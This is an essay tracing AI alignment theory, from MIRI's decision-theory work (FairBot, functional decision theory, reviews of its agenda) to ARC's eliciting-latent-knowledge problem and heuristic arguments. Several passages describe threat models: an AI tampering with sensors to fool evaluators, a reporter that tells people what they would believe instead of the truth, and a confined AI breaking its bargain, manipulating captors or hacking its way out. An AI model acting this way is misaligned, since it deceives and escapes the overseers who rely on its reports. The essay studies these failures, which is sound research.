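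However, the rule doesn't make if-then sentences reliable statements about what would have happened. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe that pays $5 for action 2. For action 1, it pays $10 if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent and nothing otherwise. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 pays $10, and otherwise takes action 2. Almost all mathematicians believe PA is consistent, so action 1 looks like the better choice.

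But suppose the agent takes action 1. It must have found a proof in PA that action 1 pays $10. PA can also prove that the agent takes action 1, because a finished computation is easy to check. So PA proves that the universe pays $10, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory proves its own consistency, so PA is inconsistent and the universe pays nothing. This whole argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets nothing", and the agent takes the $5.

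The chicken rule wouldn't have helped. If PA could prove that the agent won't take action 1, then "if the agent takes action 1, it gets $10" would be trivially provable, and the agent would take action 1. So PA has no proof that the agent won't take action 1, and the longer search can't find one. The example was meant to challenge a conjecture by Garrabrant, which used proof length to identify real consequences. It includes an argument for keeping the intuitive view that getting nothing is not really a consequence of action 1.

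Replacing proofs with probabilities causes a similar problem. An agent usually evaluates an action by estimating how likely each outcome is given that it takes that action. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, this calculation divides zero by zero. A little uncertainty makes the division possible, but the answer may still be useless. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always takes the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It expects disaster on the right because only a broken version of itself would go there, and it may always go left for this reason, without having learned anything about the right path itself.

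Agents that take their probabilities from a logical inductor's market can also get stuck avoiding an action. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a trader whose bets make one action look bad. The agent then doesn't take that action, so the trader never loses its bets and can repeat them the next day.

A designer could instead force an agent to try every action at random now and then. The agent would soon learn that $10 bills are worth $10. But Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which an agent learns the wrong lesson from random trials. A security guard applies for a job with an interviewer who can read its source code. A purely random theft may do little harm to the guard's prospects, because the interviewer can't predict it and may not think a one-off accident worth punishing. But the interviewer won't hire a guard that steals as a matter of policy.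 The guard learns from random trials what happens when it steals unpredictably, but it needs to know what would happen if it stole as a matter of policy.

### Two programs that prove they will cooperate

Löb's theorem also led to a much more encouraging result. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) considers a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. Earlier researchers had found a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it, but it defects against a version of itself with one line written differently. A program could instead try to simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, neither simulation ever finishes.

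Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each will cooperate if it can prove that the other will, so it seems equally consistent for both to cooperate or for both to defect. Slepnev was the first to prove that they cooperate. Let A be "the first program cooperates" and B be "the second program cooperates".

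1. If PA proves B, the first program finds the proof and cooperates, so A is true. Likewise, if PA proves A, then B is true.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each of them separately.
3. So if PA proves "A and B", then A and B are both true.
4. PA can verify line 3 by examining the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. If each instead cooperated unless it could prove that the other would defect, the same argument would show that both defect, although this rule sounds more generous.

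FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could do better by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot passes this extra test, and an unconditional cooperator fails it. For this second proof, PrudentBot uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It needs the axiom because FairBot defects against a constant defector only if PA contains no proof that the defector will cooperate. PA alone can't rule out such a proof, since an inconsistent theory proves everything.

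The results depend on several assumptions:

- Each program can read the exact source code that its opponent will run.
- The two programs' proof systems have enough in common. They needn't be identical, and can even contradict each other, as long as both include a shared theory that can carry out the argument.
- The programs search far enough. The main proof allows proofs of any finite length, but Barasz and colleagues say that a sufficiently large limit also works. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, developed a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited memory and speed.
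- PA is sound. Otherwise FairBot could prove that a defector will cooperate, and be exploited.

Under these assumptions, a player facing FairBot can't gain by submitting a program other than FairBot. With the twins' payoffs, a program that defects against FairBot gets $1,000, because FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and also defects. A program that cooperates gets at most $1,000,000, which is what another FairBot would get. Two FairBots are therefore a stable pair, which game theorists call a program equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the same derivation in an appendix.

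FairBot follows a rule written by its programmer. It doesn't compare the consequences of cooperating and defecting, and its code doesn't mention the payoffs. The theorem shows what happens when two programs follow the rule, which explains how readable programs can cooperate. But an agent deciding what to do in an unfamiliar situation still has to know what would happen if it acted differently. Barasz and colleagues also looked for a sense in which one program of this type could be the best possible, and found several obstacles to any nontrivial criterion.

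### The formula for functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares took a different route. Their functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. They write it in the same notation as the two older theories. Each picks the action *a* that gives the highest expected value, V:

- EDT maximizes E(V | ACT = *a*, OBS = *x*).
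- CDT maximizes E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*).
- FDT maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)).

ACT is the agent's physical action, *x* is what it has observed, and P is its probabilities. G is a graph whose arrows show which things depend on which. The operation "do" sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates whatever depends on it, directly or indirectly, and leaves everything else unchanged.

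In CDT's graph for Newcomb's problem, no arrow leads from the physical act to the prediction, so changing the act doesn't change the chance that box B is full. FDT changes the output of the decision function instead of the act. Arrows lead from this output to both the act and the prediction, because the predictor has worked out what the function will do. Taking one box is therefore worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000, as in EDT. But in the smoking lesion problem, no arrow leads from the function's output to the lesion, so an FDT agent smokes.

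FDT also treats observations differently from CDT and EDT. Suppose a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a ride to the city for $1,000 on arrival. She can detect lies 99 percent of the time. CDT and EDT agents would see no benefit in paying once they reached the city, so they can't honestly promise to, and she usually leaves them in the desert. An FDT agent considers what would follow from each output its decision function could give for the input "I have arrived in the city", without assuming that it will arrive. The driver's decision depends on that output, so the agent pays and usually gets the ride.

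FDT leaves the graph G undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with an operator called "true", which would update the agent's beliefs to a scenario where a given mathematical sentence holds. They then say it's unclear how to define this operator, and avoid needing it by having someone supply G, which must already show what would change if a fixed computation had a different output. They don't know how to construct such a graph in general, or whether their framework allows it, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

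People can learn many of the arrows in a causal graph by experiment, as when an engineer opens a valve and watches the water level. But nobody can make 6,288 + 1,048 equal something other than 7,336 to find out what else changes. Suppose developers test version 3 of an AI system and then release version 4, which differs by a few lines of code. When version 4 considers what would happen if its own function gave a different output, should it also assume a different result in the earlier test? The FDT formula gives an answer only after someone has decided whether to draw an arrow from version 4's function to that test result.

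The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the paper for a journal, which rejected it. He later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He knew of no good model for supposing something mathematically impossible. Mathematicians suppose such things in proofs by contradiction, but they accept anything that follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. On that approach, if FDT recommended two boxes, box B would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars. Schwarz also asked whether an agent that imagines its function giving a different answer to one problem should hold its answers to other problems fixed. If not, FDT might recommend an action because of the benefits of a different action in a different problem.

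Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated part of this. They regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. They add that FDT agents may only need to answer narrow questions about how predictions depend on their choices. But mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an FDT agent may be almost certain that it will take one box and still have to imagine its function giving the other answer. Schwarz suggested that the agent instead suppose it is the kind of agent who takes two boxes, which is at least possible.

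He also questioned the claim that FDT agents do better. Someone who has already received a blackmail threat can escape ruin by paying $1, and a CDT agent pays. An FDT agent refuses, because agents who refuse are less likely to receive such threats. Whether the FDT agent does better depends on whether the comparison covers only agents who already face the threat or also those who never receive one. Yudkowsky and Soares show that FDT gets more money on average in certain problems when someone gives it an accurate graph, which is narrower than showing that FDT is a general method for getting the best real-world outcomes.

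In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai suggested that academic philosophers might have taken more interest in FDT if MIRI had presented it as a source of new puzzles rather than a clear advance. He still wanted to know how to define statements about what would follow from a different output, and whether the definitions would lead to reasonable decisions. He was also puzzled that, in a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents, the CDT agents do better when everyone is paired at random to play the prisoner's dilemma and cannot tell who is who. As far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved any of the problems he listed.

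## What the decision theory work was meant to contribute to safety, 2014–2022

Few AI developers will ever face a predictor with two boxes, so it isn't obvious why an AI safety organisation would study one. MIRI gave its reasons in a technical agenda that listed decision theory among six research topics. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, divide the topics into three groups and give a reason for each:

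- Highly reliable agent designs take up four of the six topics: decision theory, uncertainty about mathematics, reasoning about smarter agents, and models of a world that contains the agent. A very capable system will meet situations that its programmers never imagined, so good test results are not enough.
- Error-tolerant designs matter because programmers will make mistakes, and most goals give a system a reason to deceive its operators or resist correction.
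- Value specification is on the list because nobody can write down exactly what beneficial behaviour is, so a system will have to learn what to value.

The problems also had to meet four conditions: researchers could make progress on them immediately, few other people were working on them, solving them would help make AI safe and not just more capable, and nobody could safely leave them to later AI systems. Program verification failed the second because it already had a large research community. Computer vision would fail the fourth because a capable automated engineer could improve it even if its own vision was poor, whereas people can't safely leave the problem of deceptive AI to a system that has reasons to deceive them.

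Decision theory fits the third condition badly, because a theory that helps an agent better achieve its goals does so whatever those goals are. Rice and Manheim (2022) report in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* that Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, had already given the risk of speeding up AI capabilities as a reason for leaving the subject.

### Solving the problem for an unlimited computer first

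Soares and Fallenstein argue for studying idealized agents with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, couldn't be a machine, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by building a tree of every possible continuation and working backwards from the ends. No real computer can build the whole tree, but a programmer who understands the method knows what a practical shortcut is supposed to approximate.

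Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence. They thought that confidence in a system required knowing precisely what problem it was meant to solve and why that system should be expected to solve it. The second part had to wait until somebody had a design for a smarter-than-human system, but theorists could start on the first.

The chess analogy supports the work on decisions and world-models better than it supports the other two topics in the group, trusting a successor and being uncertain about mathematics. Shannon could ignore limits on computing power because the rules of chess already defined checkmate, however powerful the computer. But unlimited computing power would remove those last two problems.

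Soares and Fallenstein recognized that a formal measure could score the wrong thing. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a mathematical measure of intelligence that scores an agent by the reward it collects, and the reward depends on what the agent observes. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that a high scorer would probably seize control of its observations instead of doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. Scoring the state of the world would avoid this, but someone would then have to identify the goal in the agent's description of the world. They took the simplest goal they could, an amount of diamond, and defined diamond by its atomic structure. Even diamond is hard to locate if the agent's model of physics is quantum mechanical.

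Many of the problems on their list are requests to fill such gaps. In the entry on induction, for example, they ask how to formally define the learning problem for an agent that is part of its environment. The answer would be a definition, which no proof checker can confirm, so nobody can say exactly when the problem is solved.

### What outside reviewers made of the agenda

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was funding work on risks from advanced AI, tried to assess the value of the research by asking MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. MIRI sent five, four on logical uncertainty and one on systems that reason about computations like their own. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors reviewed each of the four written papers. The advisors were Christopher Olah, Dario Amodei, Christiano and Steinhardt, the last two of whom had disagreed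 about the Löbian obstacle in 2013. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student supplied outside reviews. The fifth result, on logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer, reviewed it.

Most of the advisors did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the leading AI systems use deep learning.

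Reviewers found most of the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers would be unimpressed unless they discussed the work for longer than they had time to. If so, the low marks are weak evidence about progress, but outsiders also had no quick way to tell good work on the agenda from bad.

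None of the five results was about decision theory, and Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff. Unlike the judgement on relevance, the judgement on quality covers only part of the agenda. Open Philanthropy decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years and instead gave $500,000, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date.

A year later Open Philanthropy gave much more, $3.75 million over three years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) explains the grant mainly by a very positive review of logical induction from a highly regarded machine learning researcher. On balance, its advisors' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical that the research was valuable, but it now saw a much more robust case that the work had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. This is a reasonable basis for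 funding researchers, since people who produce one excellent result may produce another. But it still doesn't explain why a reasoner whose prices no trader can exploit forever would make anybody safer.

### Two attempts to write down the argument

Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, described MIRI's case for the work and his doubts about it. As he understood the case, people may be unable to intervene once an advanced system is capable enough. On this view, designers who lack a satisfying description of how such a system should reason and decide will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic, so they should work out the description first. Dewey and his colleagues had spent over 100 hours trying to write more detailed versions of the case, but none seemed to capture MIRI's views well. The version he settled on doesn't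 connect any topic on the agenda to a particular way a system could fail.

Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone fix, explain or design one. The closest candidate, Hutter's idealized agent AIXI, did not seem applicable to real systems. He was more hopeful about training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He thought there was about a 20 percent chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help to build aligned systems if researchers did little other alignment work. Allowing for other work, he lowered this to about 10 percent, which was still enough for him to want somebody to pursue the theory.

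He thought much more highly of the decision theory. After talking with a very small number of philosophers who had evaluated it seriously, he was "pretty sure" it was a very significant step forward for philosophy. The two opinions are compatible, and they are roughly what an outsider would conclude if formalization drift had occurred.

Soares replied in the comments on Dewey's post that he worried about early design choices that look small but make the finished system very hard to align. He compared them to the choice in the early 1970s to end text strings in the C programming language with a null character instead of storing their length, which still causes security holes. He didn't expect an advanced system's code to be free of bugs or literally proven safe. He thought AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that the field already used, and that the work of Shannon, Turing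 and Bayes was a better example of useful basic theory.

Dewey asked which failures the agenda's topics would address. Soares answered that an open problem usually doesn't correspond simply to one failure. He said that a basic understanding of counterfactual reasoning, meaning reasoning about what would happen if one acted differently, would help people understand the first generally intelligent systems, and that this would help with deception, unstable goals and much else. This may well be true, but it could be said of almost any sound theory of reasoning.

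Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, gave a more specific argument, which MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* recommended to readers. She distinguished reasoning that designers understand from reasoning that emerges inside a component they don't. The designers of AlphaGo, for instance, understood how the Go program searched through possible moves and how they had trained it, but not what its neural network had learned to do. Taylor summarized MIRI's concern as follows:

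1. The first AI systems able to change the world's situation decisively will be good at reasoning about consequences, as people are when they make plans that take months or years.
2. The default path of AI development will not put this ability in the part that designers understand.
3. It will therefore appear in a part that they don't understand.
4. There it will probably come with a more or less random goal.
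5. The result will be catastrophic.

MIRI hoped to prevent this by discovering a simple core of good reasoning that designers could build a system around. Taylor, who worked on the programme, gave a sympathetic account of it three years after the agenda. She pointed out that such a system would still need the right goal, and conceded that nobody had cleanly argued that studying topics like decision theory was the right way to find the core. The focus on those topics still rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for.

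Each of the other steps can also be disputed. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had prompted her account, doubted the first step. He expected early systems to reason about consequences only within limited domains, as AlphaGo does about moves on a board. Soares also said he did not think designers had to understand good reasoning to produce it. He would have worried less if they did, because then nobody could build a dangerous system without understanding good reasoning.

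### Understanding as the goal

By 2018 MIRI called the kind of progress it wanted "deconfusion". That year Rob Bensinger, a MIRI staff member, wrote that MIRI worked on decision theory because counterfactuals, updateless choice and coordination were a "cluster of confusing issues" that pointed to holes in the current understanding of good reasoning, not to make sure that AI systems would follow a decision theory. He argued that someone who didn't know probability theory could build a machine that reasons about probabilities by trial and error, much as evolution produced humans, but would find it hard to predict which designs were promising or to trace a fault to its cause. Soares similarly said that designing a rocket looks nothing like discovering the law of gravity, but goes much better if somebody has discovered it.

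Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found this explanation sensible but doubted that the work would help with the first powerful AI systems. He thought UDT and logical induction had little to do with understanding AlphaGo or OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, and he expected, less confidently, that the same would be true of the first powerful systems. Another participant objected that older theories of probability, games and causal decisions had greatly influenced how people came to build such programs. Shah accepted that the newer theory might one day have a similar influence, but he would be surprised to see that influence if powerful AI arrived soon.

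Shah also expected the first powerful systems to be only moderately more capable than humans. Researchers could make these systems safe by working directly on machine learning, then use them to help solve the foundational problems before building anything stronger. This conflicts with the agenda's fourth condition, that nobody could safely delegate these problems to AI systems. But Soares and Fallenstein had accepted that early systems could take over much of the work if people could trust the systems' research. The disagreement is therefore about whether ordinary machine learning methods can make a system trustworthy enough to work on the foundational problems.

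Dai made a more modest claim in 2019. He said one purpose of decision theory was to better understand AI failures caused by "flawed decision procedures implemented in or by AI". A theory only has to expose flaws to serve this purpose. The five-and-ten problem, for example, shows how an agent can go wrong through valid reasoning, even if no one knows the right way to reason.

### Four routes from theory to a safer system

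Rice and Manheim went through this literature and found that people were defending different claims under the same name. They distinguish four routes by which the theory could make AI safer:

| Route | What the research has to produce | An objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insight that is useful for safety | It may advance AI capabilities more than safety |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, perhaps with no precise theory | Imprecise ideas may be too far removed from real systems to guide their design |
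| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one advanced system that people understand | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory, or the theory too costly to apply |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any advanced agent will do | The same objections apply, and the requirement is much stronger |

Rice and Manheim use quantifiers to distinguish precise specification from prediction. Precise specification requires that people be able to understand and predict some advanced system. Prediction requires this of every advanced system, including a neural network that nobody can interpret. A theory for precise specification helps the developers in the successor example only if they use it to build their system. If they have already trained a neural network, they need a theory for prediction.

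Dai's purpose falls under incidental utility, and Bensinger's explanation under deconfusion. Dewey's complaint that axiomatic descriptions don't apply to real systems is aimed at the two routes that need a precise theory. Critics seemed to attribute the prediction route to MIRI researchers, but Rice and Manheim could find none who defended it. John Wentworth, a researcher outside MIRI, did accept it. The critics and defenders were therefore partly talking about different bridging assumptions.

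All the routes except incidental utility serve to defend the further claim that this is the most important kind of safety research. Rice and Manheim note that this claim also requires other approaches, such as safety work on machine learning, to be unlikely to succeed. Results in decision theory cannot establish that those other approaches are unlikely to succeed.

### Philosophers assess a different question

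Anyone who reads Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT without knowing MIRI's agenda will take FDT to be a theory of rational choice, and philosophers assessed it as one. Schwarz found FDT's advice in the blackmail case insane. He also complained that the paper did not mention similar proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier.

But *On Functional Decision Theory* also considers what an engineer should build, and its answer is a CDT agent that cares about others. In its version of the twins' dilemma, each twin serves five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish CDT agent confesses. An agent who cares as much about her twin's sentence as her own wants to minimize the total. If the twin stays silent, her own silence makes the total two years instead of ten. If the twin confesses, the total is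 ten years whatever she does. Silence is never worse and sometimes better, so she stays silent without any new decision theory.

Schwarz admits that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such cases practically never arise. This is a safer assumption about people than about software, which developers can copy and test before using it.

In *A critique of functional decision theory*, MacAskill (2019) suspected that FDT's supporters were mostly looking for the best decision procedure, a method for an agent to follow. CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness, standards for judging whether an act was rational, so if he was right, it is odd to compare them with FDT as rivals. Someone can believe CDT is the correct standard and still build an AI system that takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because building it has the best effects if the predictor examines the system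 afterwards. In a later online discussion, a commenter sympathetic to CDT said he knew of nobody who wanted AI systems to follow it consistently, though he admitted his sample was small.

Defenders of MIRI's approach replied that a good decision is the same whether a brain or a computer makes it, so philosophers and engineers are asking the same question. Demski added that FDT was an umbrella term for several related theories and had been left vague partly on purpose. According to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, the debate has reached an impasse between deeply held intuitions. The published form of the work led some of the most careful outside readers to examine whether paying a blackmailer is rational. The impasse matters less for safety than it may seem, because people who disagree about that question can still agree on what to build.

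### Why such agents need not be kind

Some readers who did have AI in mind concluded that an advanced AI system that reasoned like an FDT agent might cooperate with humanity, since FDT agents cooperate with their twins and pay the driver who rescued them. Soares, who wrote a long rebuttal in 2022, gave as an example a tweet suggesting that a system whose only goal is making paperclips might leave people a few stars or galaxies on game-theoretic grounds.

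He argued that these agents cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want. If a being called Omicron puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another, whatever the player is going to do, an FDT agent takes both, because the contents don't depend on its choice. In a single prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, the agent defects. The agent takes only one box if the contents depend on its choice, but the dependence can be weak. With the usual prizes, taking one box is better as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

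Suppose people have confined a paperclip-making system and are deciding whether to release it in exchange for half the universe. They study its code, understand some of it, and guess that there is a 50 percent chance it will keep the bargain. An expected quarter of the universe seems like a good deal, so they let it out. They would also have released a system that planned to betray them, because it would have looked the same. Since their decision did not depend on whether this system would keep its word, the system gets twice as many paperclips by breaking its word.

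People could make a real bargain with an AI system only if they understood it well enough to tell whether it would keep its side. Soares thought that anyone with that much understanding could more easily build a system that helps people unconditionally. He also thought the system was far more likely to manipulate its captors or hack its way out.

Soares considered several ways of rescuing the bargain. In one, people promise that if they survive, they will run many copies of the system and reward the copies that cooperate, so that the original can't tell whether it is a copy. If the reward is 1 percent of the universe, a system that cooperates gets 51 percent, which is half the universe plus the reward, while a system that takes everything gets 100 percent. Soares allowed that people might survive in some form. For example, a paperclip maker might store scans of human brains in case friendly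 aliens would pay for them, but that would depend on the aliens' kindness and not on the system's decision theory.

Soares's argument relies on an account of when one choice depends on another, which he acknowledged the theory still lacked. The Omicron case is clear without such an account, but the release decision is harder, because people who half understand a system may still be slightly better than chance at telling whether it would betray them. He answered that the system could examine how they had made their decision and become almost certain that they had looked in the wrong place. The general point is more secure, because FDT tells an agent to maximize its own utility, so human welfare counts only if it is part of that utility or useful for increasing it.

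### What would count as being less confused

If, as Bensinger says, nobody at MIRI intended a real AI system to run FDT, the fact that none does is not evidence of drift. MIRI did not invent this defense after the reviews, since the chess argument in the 2014 agenda was already about finding the concepts that later designers would need. Soares and Fallenstein also hoped for an eventual explanation of why a particular system would behave well. Deconfusion is a weaker aim, so it is easier to achieve, but failure is also harder to detect.

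Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that the techniques people could adapt for a safe AI would probably have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, and that complicated aspects would not carry over to real systems. On this view, nobody expected the theorems themselves to transfer, so a mismatch between a theorem's assumptions and a neural network isn't a failure. That protects the research from an unfair test, but it also removes the most obvious way to find out that a line of work has gone wrong.

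Soares's rebuttal could count as one success. In it, he used decision theory to expose a mistake that matters for safety, since someone who expected any sufficiently clever AI to bargain with humanity might worry too little about its goals. However, he described the mistake as common only in "the tiny fragment of the world" that knew about these theories. The rebuttal was useful, but it can hardly justify the theory, which helped to cause the confusion.

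A more convincing success would be a design decision that came out differently because someone understood counterfactual reasoning better. When Dewey asked for precedents, Soares offered the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. Those examples show that basic theory can matter, but not that this theory does, and people remember those names because their theories turned out to be useful. One could test Bensinger's claim by checking whether researchers who have studied these puzzles predict the faults of a proposed AI design better than equally able engineers who haven't. Dewey wanted people to try applying early results to existing AI systems, and he thought even failed attempts would be very informative.

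Deconfusion can also drift without tests of this kind. Researchers could perfectly understand how an ideal agent should reason about its copies and predictors while developers remain as confused as before about why their neural network deleted its log.

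## Describing the failure before the theorem: the Alignment Research Center, 2021–2026

Researchers can also begin with a failure and leave the mathematics for later. Christiano did this after founding the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) start *Eliciting latent knowledge* from a system that has learned something its users need to know but was never trained to tell them. They call the task of getting it to answer honestly ELK, after the title, and describe in plain language how a series of proposed solutions could fail.

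### The diamond and the camera

The Alignment Research Center's example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI system operates to protect a diamond. Part of the system is a predictor, a model trained to predict what the camera will show after a possible sequence of actions, given the current footage. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage people would rate highly. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge only the footage.

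One sequence of actions might swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predicted footage would look perfect, but the predictor could hardly get it right without somehow representing the tampering behind it. The developers would therefore like to ask it, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Installing more cameras might not solve the problem, because a sufficiently capable system might find a way to fool those too.

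### One round between builder and breaker

Christiano and his co-authors study such proposals through a game. A builder suggests a way to train the system, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which the training goes wrong.

1. The builder adds a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal work. People train it on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answers, and hope that it will stay honest in harder ones.
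2. The breaker supposes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The variables differ. The predictor's net records what is at each point in space, while the human one has a single variable for where the diamond is.
3. The builder describes the reporter they want. It finds the points where the predictor has placed the diamond and translates them into the human variable. This is the direct translator.
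4. The breaker describes another reporter that the same training could produce. It takes the predicted footage, works out what a person watching it would believe, and gives that as its answer. This is the human simulator.
5. The builder may now argue that training would favour the direct translator. But in the training examples people know what happened, so the two reporters give identical answers and get identical scores. If people ever label an example wrongly, the human simulator scores better, because it copies the mistake.

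The breaker wins because the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe once the system finds a form of tampering that people can't see.

The builder next proposes having a person secretly plan the tampering and then label the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The planner exploits number 9, while an observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets a bad score. But a reporter that checks all one hundred could get a perfect score and still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows. The builder then brings in AI assistants to teach people the physics. The breaker answers that training a predictor may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process that also explains it to people. Finally, the builder has people adopt whichever model of the world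 predicts best, and the breaker points out that this model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond". Soares and Fallenstein had met the same difficulty in their example of diamond and quantum mechanics.

ARC later ran a prize contest for new proposals. One strategy in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds that look the same on camera, but in one, someone has stolen the diamond. It rewards reporters that are sensitive to the difference, which a human simulator can't be. A breaker might reply that a reporter could earn this reward by varying its answers with another hidden fact, such as the number of thieves.

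### Informal arguments with strict rules

To win, the breaker has to show the reporter giving a clearly wrong answer to a question about something concrete, such as whether a diamond was stolen, when the model understands the question and knows the right answer. Raising doubts about what "honest" means isn't enough. Christiano and colleagues rarely needed full precision to see who would win a round, but they held that it should always be possible to fill in the details. If someone tried to make a counterexample precise and couldn't, that would be a sign that they had relied too much on intuition.

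No trained model literally reasons with one large Bayes net, but this matters less here than it did for MIRI's proof-searching agents. A theorem that a method is safe for an idealized system helps only if real systems resemble the idealized one. The builder, however, claims that a method works whatever the system turns out to be like, so one possible system on which it fails is enough to refute the claim. ARC may therefore reject methods that would have worked on every system anyone builds. It accepted this risk because a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, before anyone had time to replace it.

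In December 2021 Christiano and his co-authors expected significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes its writer's earlier view that ELK was philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models. By 2025 ARC had changed its agenda. Others have since tried to formalize ELK directly. Friedl and colleagues (2026), for example, use diagrams of cause and influence to define what it means for a system to report its beliefs honestly.

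### Estimates that can be overturned

ARC's own mathematical work began with trying to explain why a model behaves as it does. In ordinary footage, the camera shows a diamond because a diamond is in the room. If developers could explain why the predictor does well on such footage, they might notice when a new prediction looks good for a different reason. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It would catch the tampering without requiring anyone to find how the model represents the diamond.

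Nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network predicts well, so the explanation could hardly be a proof. ARC looked for something weaker, the heuristic argument, which it took up in the 2022 paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by making plausible assumptions where proof is unavailable, chiefly that two things are independent unless they have a known connection.

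Mathematicians argue this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about one n in 190. Such pairs become rarer among larger numbers, but slowly enough that the estimated total is infinite, though nobody has proved that there are infinitely many.

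The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. That is wrong, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, and 2 is the only even prime. Once the argument accounts for this connection, the estimate drops to a single pair, 2 and 3. A valid proof never has to be withdrawn in this way. ARC claims only that whenever a heuristic argument fails, a better one shows why.

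The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar principle, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s, for example, he would expect someone to be able to explain it.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Gowers's principle is too vague to prove or refute. Neyman (2025), in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, gives ARC's best attempt at a precise version. It concerns reversible circuits, which are networks of simple gates that never send two different inputs to the same output. The circuit C takes in 3n bits, each a 0 or a 1, and puts out 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is:

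*There is a polynomial-time algorithm V that receives a reversible circuit C and an advice string π, such that*

- *for every C that has property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V(C, π) = 1;*
- *for 99 percent of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.*

"Polynomial" means roughly that the running time and the length of the advice don't grow too quickly as the circuit gets larger. Neyman suggests making a random circuit by stacking n² layers. Each layer randomly divides the 3n wires into groups of three and sends each group through one of n gates. Each gate applies a function chosen at random from the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

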